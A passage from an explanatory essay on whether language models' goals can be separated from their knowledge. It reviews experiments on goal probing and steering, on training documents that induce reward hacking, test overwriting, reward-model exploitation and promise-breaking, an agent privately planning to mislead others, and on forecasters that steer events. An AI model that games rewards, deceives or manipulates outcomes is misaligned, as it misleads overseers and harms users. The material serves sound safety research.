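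They mainly criticise a measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It rates how directed a system is towards a goal by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if a black hole pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, trying to reach the black hole and wandering at random lead to the same result. Whether the measure can handle this case depends on the mathematical setup. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

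Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one. They are right, but this matters less in practice than they suggest. If two descriptions of a goal imply different behaviour, researchers can create a situation where the behaviour would differ, such as a maze with cheese in one corner and some other food in another. Experiments will never rule out every description but one, but it may be enough for a programmer to know whether a model's goal is a working program or only passing the tests.

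Identifying a goal by looking inside the system is also difficult. Different networks may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to identify from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance.

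This experiment is weak evidence against the methods described above. Karvonen and the Anthropic researchers read activations within a single network, where a direction can keep its meaning across inputs, whereas this probe had to find a pattern common to the weights of hundreds of separate networks. Sorting data points into groups is also very different from preferring one outcome to another. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a direction found in one model may mean nothing in another.

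Later work answers part of the criticism. Sofroniew and colleagues used their probes to predict which emotions would change the model's choices, then confirmed the predictions by steering, without needing an agreed definition of a goal. Their results don't show exactly what the model's goals are. Levine, writing in September 2026, treats the definition of a goal as an open problem and calls steering "often brittle and unreliable". Karvonen had found one reason for steering's unreliability in the chess model, where deleting a pawn from the internal board also made the other pawns less distinct.

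Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, but they accept that existing measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. Simulations are a good way to identify a system's goals in the behavioural sense, but they don't show whether a change in its behaviour comes from its knowledge or its preferences.

### What would settle it

Consider again a model that passes programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Suppose researchers find a direction in its activations that is strong when the model cheats and weak when it doesn't. They could then look for four results:

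- With the direction turned down, the model stops cheating, but it can still say which programs would pass and how someone could cheat.
- With the direction turned up and the usual trick blocked, the model finds another way to pass.
- If researchers leave the direction alone and change what the model believes about the grader, it changes its method and still aims to pass.
- The direction has the same effects when the model is playing a different character or working from a different prompt.

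The first result would put the model in the bottom row of the earlier table, with a changed choice and unchanged predictions. The unchanged predictions matter because a model might also stop cheating if it could no longer recognise cheats. If the model found a new trick, that would rule out a fixed habit as the explanation for its cheating. Changing the model's beliefs tests whether they can change while the goal stays the same. The last result would show that the goal belongs to the model rather than to the character or the prompt.

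If a model showed all four results, its goal would be separable from its knowledge, at least for that outcome. If every change that stopped the cheating also made the model's predictions worse, its knowledge and its goal would probably depend on the same mechanisms. Because steering is unreliable, researchers should first try the method on a model whose goal they already know, such as one that learned a hidden objective from its training documents.

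Failing to find such a direction would be much weaker evidence than finding one. The goal might be spread across many separate habits, or it might vary too little in the data for a probe to detect, as with the wish to win in the chess games.

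## Whether learning facts changes what a model tends to do

Another way to test whether a network's knowledge and goals can change separately is to teach it new facts and watch what it does. Hume held that new facts move people only through desires they already have. Language models seem to be an exception when the facts are about their own behavior. A model trained on text that describes what an AI assistant does may start doing the same, even if nobody rewards it or tells it to.

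This happens because of how people use the model. A language model computes

p_θ(reply | conversation so far),

the probability that the assistant gives a particular reply. Someone who reads this number has a forecast of what the assistant will do. A chatbot program instead draws a reply at random from the same probabilities and sends it to the user, which turns the forecast into conduct. Suppose that new documents raise the probability of a flattering reply from 0.1 to 0.4. The model now predicts more flattery, and the assistant flatters people four times as often. A weather model that predicts more rain doesn't make it rain, because no program turns its forecasts into weather.

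The detective in Anscombe's example only recorded what the shopper bought. But suppose he had written his list in advance, as a prediction, and someone had given it to the shopper to buy from. Then any change in what the detective expected would change what the shopper bought.

### A chatbot that answers in German

Learning a description of a behavior doesn't automatically make a model act that way. Training on the English sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" directly raises only the probability of that sentence. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model would also start answering in German.

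Researchers invented seven chatbots with different tasks. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They trained the largest version of GPT-3, a base model, on descriptions of the chatbots but gave it no examples of these seven performing their tasks. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question without mentioning its task.

When the training data repeated each chatbot description 300 times in the same words, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time. The untrained model did so 2% of the time, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Replacing the copies with paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the figure to 17%. Larger models did better. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were much worse at acting on them. Acting on them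 was harder still when one document gave the chatbot's task, another gave its maker, and the prompt mentioned only the maker; the best model then succeeded 9% of the time.

### What the documents did and what the reward did

Commercial models have had much more training than this, so it matters which effects come from documents and which from later rewards. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues separated the two by training a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions and then using reinforcement learning while it wrote film reviews. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10 more. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German.

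After 500 updates, models that had trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time and earned 9.16 points on average. Models trained without those descriptions never found the bonus for German replies and levelled off just below 1 point. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does already. The descriptions made German replies likely enough to occur, and the reward then made them more frequent. By the end, the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behavior no longer depended on the description.

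*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a study led by Samuel Marks, applied a similar combination to something closer to a goal. Its documents described biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), models that learned what reward models prefer then behaved accordingly. Marks's team also trained their model to exploit some of the biases, and it then exploited others that it had seen only in the documents.

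The further training left out some of the biases, so the model must have learned about those from the documents. The further training could have taught it to try to please reward models, and it could then have used the documents as a list of ways to do so. This would fit the inertness claim, since the preference would have come from the further training rather than the documents. But if the documents also described assistants exploiting the biases, they could have contributed to the tendency too. Measuring each contribution would take two more models, one trained only on the documents and one given only the further training.

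### Documents about cheating

Training an assistant on documents can change its behaviour even when the new behaviour isn't rewarded. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work published in 2025. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of fictional documents. One set described Claude as driven to maximise reward and often cheating to get it, and the other described it as always doing what the user intended. Neither set contained an example of cheating.

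After training on one set or the other, the models attempted tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. These are the rates of cheating for the two most capable models:

| Model | Before the documents | After documents about cheating | After documents about honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest experimental model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

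The documents about cheating roughly doubled the rates, but one of the smaller models showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why. The largest model also reasoned about maximising reward more often, in 7.3% of cases compared with 0.5% before. The documents about honest work raised this figure too, to 2.2%, which suggests that even discouraging text can make a model think more about a subject. Hu and colleagues think the increase occurred because some of these documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

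Realistic further training removed most of the worst effects. In 0.09% of cases, the model trained on documents about cheating had tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code, and this rate fell to about zero. Smaller increases in cheating and political flattery remained in some versions.

Training on documents about cheating may also leave a tendency that ordinary tests miss. In one experiment, further training reduced reward-seeking to very low levels in all the models, so a developer testing them at that point would have seen little difference between them. When the researchers then rewarded the models for cheating, those that had earlier trained on such documents became substantially more reward-seeking than the rest.

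### Growing up on stories about AI

These experiments all added documents to a model that had already finished pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. For two of them, the researchers added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AIs that behaved well or badly when a lot was at stake.

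The test gave each model a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The figures show how often each base model chose the misaligned action when the prompt cast it as an AI assistant:

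| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, perhaps partly because ordinary web text already contains plenty of bad ones. The good examples also helped on questions that no synthetic document covered, while the bad ones had no effect on those questions.

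The researchers then trained all the models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had learned from good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, versus 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Despite the initial harm from the bad examples, the model trained on them also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away when a model represents it clearly.

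Developers may not need to start from scratch, since adding the good examples in a short stage at the end of base training worked nearly as well. Adding them lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Also, asking a base model to choose between two written options is very close to asking what it expects an AI assistant to do, so a change in its answers is clearer evidence of a change in its expectations than of a change in what it would do over a long task.

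Other evidence on whether such effects last is mixed. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one group found the benefits of similar documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

### A belief the model states but doesn't generalise from

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make its conduct worse in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened in the earlier experiment with insecure code by Betley and colleagues (2025) and in the cheating models of Jose and Stastny. Telling the cheating models that the cheating was acceptable kept the bad behaviour from spreading beyond it.

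They then tried to teach the model the same thing before the reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this. It defended the idea in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably.

The documents made the later misalignment worse. Across training runs, cheating models that had trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined tests of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those that had not. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character, and that this outweighed the new message. When other documents linked cheating to particular ethical views previously unconnected with it, models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

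Asking a model whether it agrees with a document isn't enough to tell how the document will affect its behaviour. The model stated one belief about cheating, but it generalised as though cheating were still a sign of bad character.

### Facts about actions and facts about agents

Defenders of the inertness claim have a good reply to these experiments. On the simulator view, the documents taught each model which character to continue, and the text already contained that character's preferences. "Pangolin answers in German" describes an agent's policy rather than the consequences of an action, so none of the models had to learn that answering in German leads to anything good.

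This reply is right, but it narrows the claim. A language model's picture of the world includes AI assistants, and the model writes the words of one. If the picture is accurate, it includes a policy for the model's own outputs. The policy takes effect because a program draws replies from the model's predictions. A chess program that stored the sentence "this program always loses" would keep winning, because it chooses moves by their scores. The language model gets its tendency from a prediction and a rule for turning predictions into actions, like the creature that minimises surprise by heading for a dark room.

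Researchers could tell the two readings apart by training models on documents that state facts about outcomes but don't describe what any agent does. The documents might report, for instance, that a certain command deletes a company's backups. One model would prefer to keep the backups, another would prefer to delete them, and a third would have no preference. If facts only help a model get what it already prefers, the first should avoid the command, the second should use it more, and the third shouldn't change. If the facts supply a preference by themselves, all three should change in the same direction.

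### Teaching a model what earns reward

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, came close to this experiment. Their documents described what different authorities want from AI-written code. The researchers left out descriptions of how AI models respond, so that a model couldn't simply imitate those responses. In one set of documents, the automatic graders used in training reward one way of building a list in Python, and users prefer another. A second set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained a copy of the same model on each set and compared the code the copies wrote.

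The researchers first tried this on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version followed the authority it had learned to please. When the documents described graders and users as disagreeing, the versions trained to please them changed their behavior in opposite directions. The documents therefore changed what the models did but did not determine whom they tried to please.

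The researchers then used two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest but can complete its programming task by breaking the promise. The figures show how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents: graders reward finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: graders reward honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
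|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, although the documents differed in the same way as before. This would be expected if reinforcement learning had made the model give more weight to the graders' verdict. In the earlier formula for comparing two actions, the documents change the bracket for what each action leads to, while reinforcement learning changes the bracket for how much that result is worth.

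A general improvement in using new facts is unlikely to explain the late checkpoint's result. In tests of coding style, the model sided with graders more often as the run went on, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

However, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because both sets repeatedly mentioned honesty. If so, mentioning honesty changed the model's behavior regardless of the documents' claims about it. The documents were also about what people and graders want, so the experiment doesn't purely test facts about outcomes. Still, it is the best evidence here that such facts affect behavior through a preference the model already has.

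### Descriptions of other people

Training on documents can change an assistant's behavior even when the documents are about its users. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on matching sets of documents about how people use AI. The sets differed only in the users' main motive. In one set, users mostly want to help others, and in another they mostly want to exploit them.

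Some of the results look like ordinary caution. In one game, a model could send part of $10 to another player, who received triple the amount sent and could return some of it. After seeing that a player had repeatedly exploited others, the models trained on exploitative users sent that player an average of 8 cents, compared with $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. Distrust of people would explain the difference without any change in the models' preferences.

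Distrust explains the results of a fishing game less well. Five agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so catching 10 tons each would have kept the lake full. When four agents ran the original model and the fifth ran a version trained on documents about exploitative users, the fifth took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. None of the 15 groups sustained the fish stock for a year. In the first month of every run, the fifth agent also privately planned to mislead the others. The same training made the model more willing to help with malicious requests, whereas suspicion of users should make it less willing.

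The model seems to have adopted some of the behaviour it had learned to expect from people. The lake in the game also collapsed in every run when Kumar and colleagues used new documents that left out most descriptions of assistants' behaviour, so descriptions of misbehaving assistants were not the cause. The agents in the game had human names, and the model may have been writing them as the kind of people the documents had taught it to expect.

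Kumar and colleagues trained two more models on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault, which comes closer to teaching facts without describing any agent's conduct. These models didn't become suspicious of users in the same way. We don't know whether they still shared the fish, because the researchers couldn't get meaningful results from them in that game.

### Whether naming the source would block the effect

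LawZero plans to rewrite text to attribute it to its source, so that a predictor doesn't adopt what it reads. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the predictor to learn from repeated false claims about the people who make them, without necessarily becoming more likely to make such claims itself. Bengio and colleagues similarly want the predictor to treat a stated goal as evidence to explain, without adopting the goal.

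There is some evidence that models can use labels of this kind. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources. When one source was right about 75% of the chatbots the model could check, the model gave that source's version for new chatbots 92% of the time. But this test only required the model to recall a description, and the researchers' early attempts to test whether it would act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

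Other results suggest that labels may not be enough. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many synthetic documents as obviously machine-written but still changed its beliefs after training on them. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) in which models adopted claims that their training documents marked as false. These models had ordinary next-token training, so a network trained with LawZero's objective might handle labels better.

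Even perfect labelling would protect a model only from false descriptions. Suppose researchers correctly report that AI assistants often cheat when a task is impossible. A model that predicts well should then predict that an assistant given such a task will often cheat. If a program carries out the actions the model predicts for an assistant, the assistant will often cheat on impossible tasks.

LawZero's plan to limit users to questions of fact is a better defence, but only while that limit is in place, because then no program turns predictions about an assistant into the assistant's replies.

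## Whether a predictor comes to steer what it predicts

A forecast can change events even when no program acts on it, because people read it and respond. If a newspaper publishes its AI's forecast that a bank is likely to collapse, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may collapse as a result. When announcing a prediction changes the probability of what it predicts, researchers call this performative prediction, a term from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

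Suppose, for illustration, that announcing a 5% chance of a run on the bank leaves the chance at 5%, while announcing 99% raises it to 99%. Either forecast is accurate once the newspaper has printed it, but one of them scores better. Under the logarithmic penalty from pre-training, an accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This comes to about 0.20 nats for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast (a nat is the unit of the penalty when the logarithms are natural). If two forecasters each covered 100 such banks, about five banks would suffer runs under the first and about 99 under the second. The second would have the better record because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. An editor who kept the more accurate forecaster would therefore keep the one that ruined the banks, even though nobody gave it a preference about banks.

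A predictor comes to steer what it predicts only if its forecasts affect events and something selects forecasters by how those events turned out. A model trained once on a fixed collection of old newspapers meets neither condition during training, because every bank in the collection has already failed or survived. It may learn that forecasts can cause bank runs, but its training never rewards it for causing one.

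In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), staff at an imaginary company argue over whether their general-purpose predictor will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. One reassuring answer is that training only corrects the predictor's errors and never searches for a prophecy that would fulfil itself. But the predictor may resemble a prediction market, where a trader can bet on an event and then make it happen. If parts of a network gain influence by having been right, a part that makes its own forecasts come true will gain influence too.

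### Selecting for influence by accident

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learning program starts to exploit its influence. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour could improve the program's score but training would not lead the program to learn it.

In the simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero. Guessing zero for both gives the lowest average error on the current round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying on the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the current round, but removes the other number's variance from the error on the next. If that variance is larger than 0.25, a program that keeps guessing this way has a lower total error than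 one that always guesses zero.

With ordinary training, the predictor kept guessing zero and so passed the test. Ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the error on the current round, so a benefit on the next round does not affect the adjustment. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning programs. It runs several copies of a program, compares their scores after a number of rounds, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had drifted into the bad guess then had an easier task and scored better, so they could be selected for copying. This often led to high failure rates, although the measure of performance had not changed.

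Setting a program to value only immediate reward also does not reliably stop it from choosing actions that help only later. In a second test, researchers had a program with this setting play a game against its own past self, in which cooperating would increase its reward only in later rounds. It should never have cooperated, but some versions using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes did.

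Krueger and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends news articles. Its recommendations could change users' interests and affect which users stayed. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The service also changed its user base more for the same accuracy. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so it shows only that the method of selection can strengthen them.

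Their remedy was to move each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not be there to benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. A developer could therefore fix the problem in a small test and still have it in a product.

### Why honest scoring stops working

Forecasters have long used "proper" scoring rules, such as the logarithmic penalty and squared error, under which a person gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and observes that most later work has kept it.

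Without the assumption, even a forecaster with only one accurate answer available may prefer an inaccurate one. Suppose the chance that a concert sells out is 24% plus a fifth of whatever the forecaster announces. Announcing 30% makes the chance 30%, so that forecast is accurate, and no other is. Its expected squared error is 0.210. If the forecaster announces 23% instead, the chance becomes 28.6% and the expected squared error falls to 0.207. This forecast is nearly six percentage points too low, but it makes a sell-out less likely and the result slightly easier to predict. For small reductions in the forecast, the greater predictability lowers the expected error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

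Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which any false report lowers the expected score), there are situations where the only accurate forecast does not get the best score. They also show that if the relationship between forecast and event is smooth and drawn from a reasonably broad range of possibilities, an accurate forecast short of complete certainty almost never gets the best score.

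Their own bank-run example has three accurate forecasts. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The logarithmic penalty gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally, but an exaggerated forecast of 97% scores higher than both. A forecaster that maximised its score would therefore mislead its readers slightly and cause a run it could have avoided.

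A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. When there are only two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rule makes the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But such rules have to penalise errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others, which would be impractical for training an AI or paying a person. They also still favour either the highest or the lowest of the accurate forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee accuracy to within an arbitrarily small error. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model covers only yes-or-no predictions and adds audits.

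The errors can be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each and found the best-scoring forecast in each world. The distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones averaged 0.10, and in a quarter of the worlds it was above 0.138. These were simple artificial worlds, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in banking or politics.

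### Retraining on what happened

The results above concern a forecaster that takes its forecast's effects into account when choosing it. In most retraining, developers instead collect what happened after the last forecast, treat it as fixed, and fit a new forecast to it. In the bank example, each new forecast then equals f of the previous one. If the first forecast is 50%, the next two are about 48% and 45%, and the series falls towards 10%. If the first is 70%, the next two are about 72% and 74%, and the series rises towards 90%.

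Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of this kind because they lead to accurate forecasts without favouring the most predictable outcome. They find a similar result in prediction markets, as long as each trader is too small to move the price much. These results support honest forecasting, but whether the bank survives still depends on where the forecasts happened to start.

Language models already go through this process slowly. People publish model-written text, and developers later train new models on data that includes it. Suppose a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Students learn it from the model and repeat it in blogs and papers, which helps make the world more like the model's predictions. The next model trains on those blogs and papers, and if it can produce the same explanation, training will strengthen whatever computation produces it.

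The loop is slow for now because developers train new versions only occasionally, on text that is already old. Updating models continuously would speed it up, and a model with live internet access can read the effects of earlier outputs without retraining. Faster feedback might also help models learn more about themselves, since recognising their own earlier text would help them predict what comes next.

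This loop favours text that people copy, which may be neither the most accurate nor the most predictable. It would start to favour predictability if developers also chose between models, or between training methods, by how well the models predicted new text that they had influenced. That choice would serve the same function as population-based training in Krueger's experiments.

### Whether a goal is a kind of prediction

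Active inference is one way to describe this loop. In Levine's summary, a goal is a prediction that the agent works to make true. The creature in the earlier example puts on a coat because its goal distribution makes cold surprising.

Suppose the creature's goal distribution gives "warm" a probability of 0.9 and "cold" 0.1. It expects to be warm with probability 0.95 if it wears a coat and 0.3 if it doesn't. Surprise is calculated like the pre-training penalty, but from the goal distribution's probabilities, which gives 0.11 for being warm and 2.30 for being cold. The creature compares the expected surprise of its two options:

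| Goal distribution | With a coat | Without a coat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm 0.9, cold 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.64 | Coat |
| Warm 0.1, cold 0.9 | 2.19 | 0.76 | No coat |

On one reading, the theory removes the distinction between belief and desire. When prediction and observation don't match, a creature can either revise its prediction or change its surroundings, and the same mathematical quantity measures both. Belief and desire would then be one kind of state, which would resemble a belief when perception corrects the mismatch and a desire when action does. The retraining loop fits this reading quite well. A language model's probabilities describe what people write and also help determine what they will write, and the model needs no separate record of what they ought to write.

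On the opposing reading, the theory only relabels desire. The creature in the table has the same expectations about coats in both rows, and only its goal distribution changes. Levine shows that the logarithm of the goal distribution serves as a utility function, and that any bounded utility function over observations can be written as such a logarithm plus a constant. Active inference also gives the creature a bonus for observations it expects to learn from, which Levine describes as a second kind of preference. The theory therefore has at least as many preferences as ordinary decision theory.

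The second reading is more convincing for the creature, because someone could reverse its goal without changing anything it expects. The first is more convincing for the retraining loop, which has no goal distribution to reverse. But the model's influence on the world there comes from people who copy its text and developers who train on it. If either group stopped, the same network would make the same predictions, but they would not affect later ones. The loop is therefore no exception to the inertness claim, since a model of consequences gets this influence from the process around it.

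### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle has no incentive to influence events through its answers, because it is scored only on answers that nobody reads. A machine receives each answer and occasionally, at random, hides it from everyone. Developers later score the hidden answers against what happened. The oracle's best strategy is therefore always to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

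A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the answer may be wrong once people do read it. Gwern points out that route-planning programs such as Google Maps and Waze change the traffic they describe, because so many drivers follow them. An oracle might correctly predict that a side street will be clear if nobody reads the prediction, but the street would be jammed once thousands of drivers had read it. The method works better for questions where reading the answer has little effect on the outcome, such as when a comet will return.

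Scoring only the hidden answers also yields little training data. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 forecasts produce only 100 scores. Hiding more would help, but a weather service could hardly withhold hurricane warnings to train its forecaster. The method requires that the oracle have no way to affect the result except through its answer. If a second copy of the oracle answers the same question and people read that answer, the prediction can still affect the result even when the first copy's answer is hidden.

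### Asking what would follow from each answer

LawZero wants forecasts that account for their own effects. Fornasiere and colleagues propose querying the predictor with "If you were to output q, how likely is Y?" for different values of q. In the bank example, the predictor would give a 48% chance of a run if it output 50%, and a 90% chance if it output 90%. Each answer is an ordinary prediction about a hypothetical case, and training never rewards the predictor based on which value people eventually publish. A separate program can then look for a value that remains accurate once published.

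The predictor may answer these questions badly, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers is an open problem. Records show what happened after the published forecast, but not what would have happened after a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain how well this training would carry over to a financial panic.

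Sometimes no forecast is accurate once published. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose forecast chance of a run is above 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%. Every other bank has a 70% chance. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. Bengio and colleagues would have the surrounding program publish the forecast that comes closest to being accurate. Here that is 50%, although the real chance would be 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that at least one forecast is always accurate unless the response to forecasts has a sudden jump.

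If several forecasts would be accurate, something has to choose between them, and the choice affects what happens. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast. In the first bank example, this rule would favour 5% over 99%, and the bank would probably survive. In Oesterheld's version, the least committal of the three accurate forecasts is 60%. The rule would then expose depositors to a 60% chance of a run, even though an equally accurate forecast would have made the chance 10%.

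Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding program to choose the accurate forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, provided that people can inspect the rule. The rule would select the 10% forecast, which is better for the bank, but like the guardrail, it puts a preference in the code around the predictor. When a forecast influences the outcome so much that several different values would be accurate, publishing any of them steers the outcome.

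### Evidence from systems in use

There is plenty of evidence that predictions affect events, but little that deployed predictors have learned to exploit this. Gwern reports that people regularly accuse Google Maps and Waze of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. That meets the first condition for steering, but it doesn't show that anyone selected the programs for making traffic easier to predict. A program that sends everyone down the same side street may only be failing to account for its own influence.

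Recommendation services are more likely to come to steer what they predict, because their owners can measure what users do next and keep whichever version performs best. But many no longer only predict. Gwern cites YouTube's change from predicting the next video to using a reinforcement learning method. If such a system changes what people want to watch, the most likely explanation is that its developers rewarded it for the results of its recommendations, so the case would be poor evidence that prediction alone leads to steering.

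Krueger and colleagues ran experiments in artificial environments, and Oesterheld and colleagues did calculations about ideal forecasters. Neither group tested a deployed model. They showed that selection on realised accuracy can favour predictors that influence what they predict, but not how often this happens in practice, where a forecast's effect may be too small or too slow to affect selection.

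A company that publishes many forecasts could test directly whether selection leads predictors to steer events. It could withhold some forecasts at random and develop two lines of predictors, choosing each new version in one line by its record on published forecasts and in the other by its record on withheld ones. If publishing the first line's forecasts made events more predictable, and publishing the second line's did not, then the first line would have come to steer through selection. The test would need thousands of forecasts with quick results, so it would be far easier to run on traffic or advertising than on banks.
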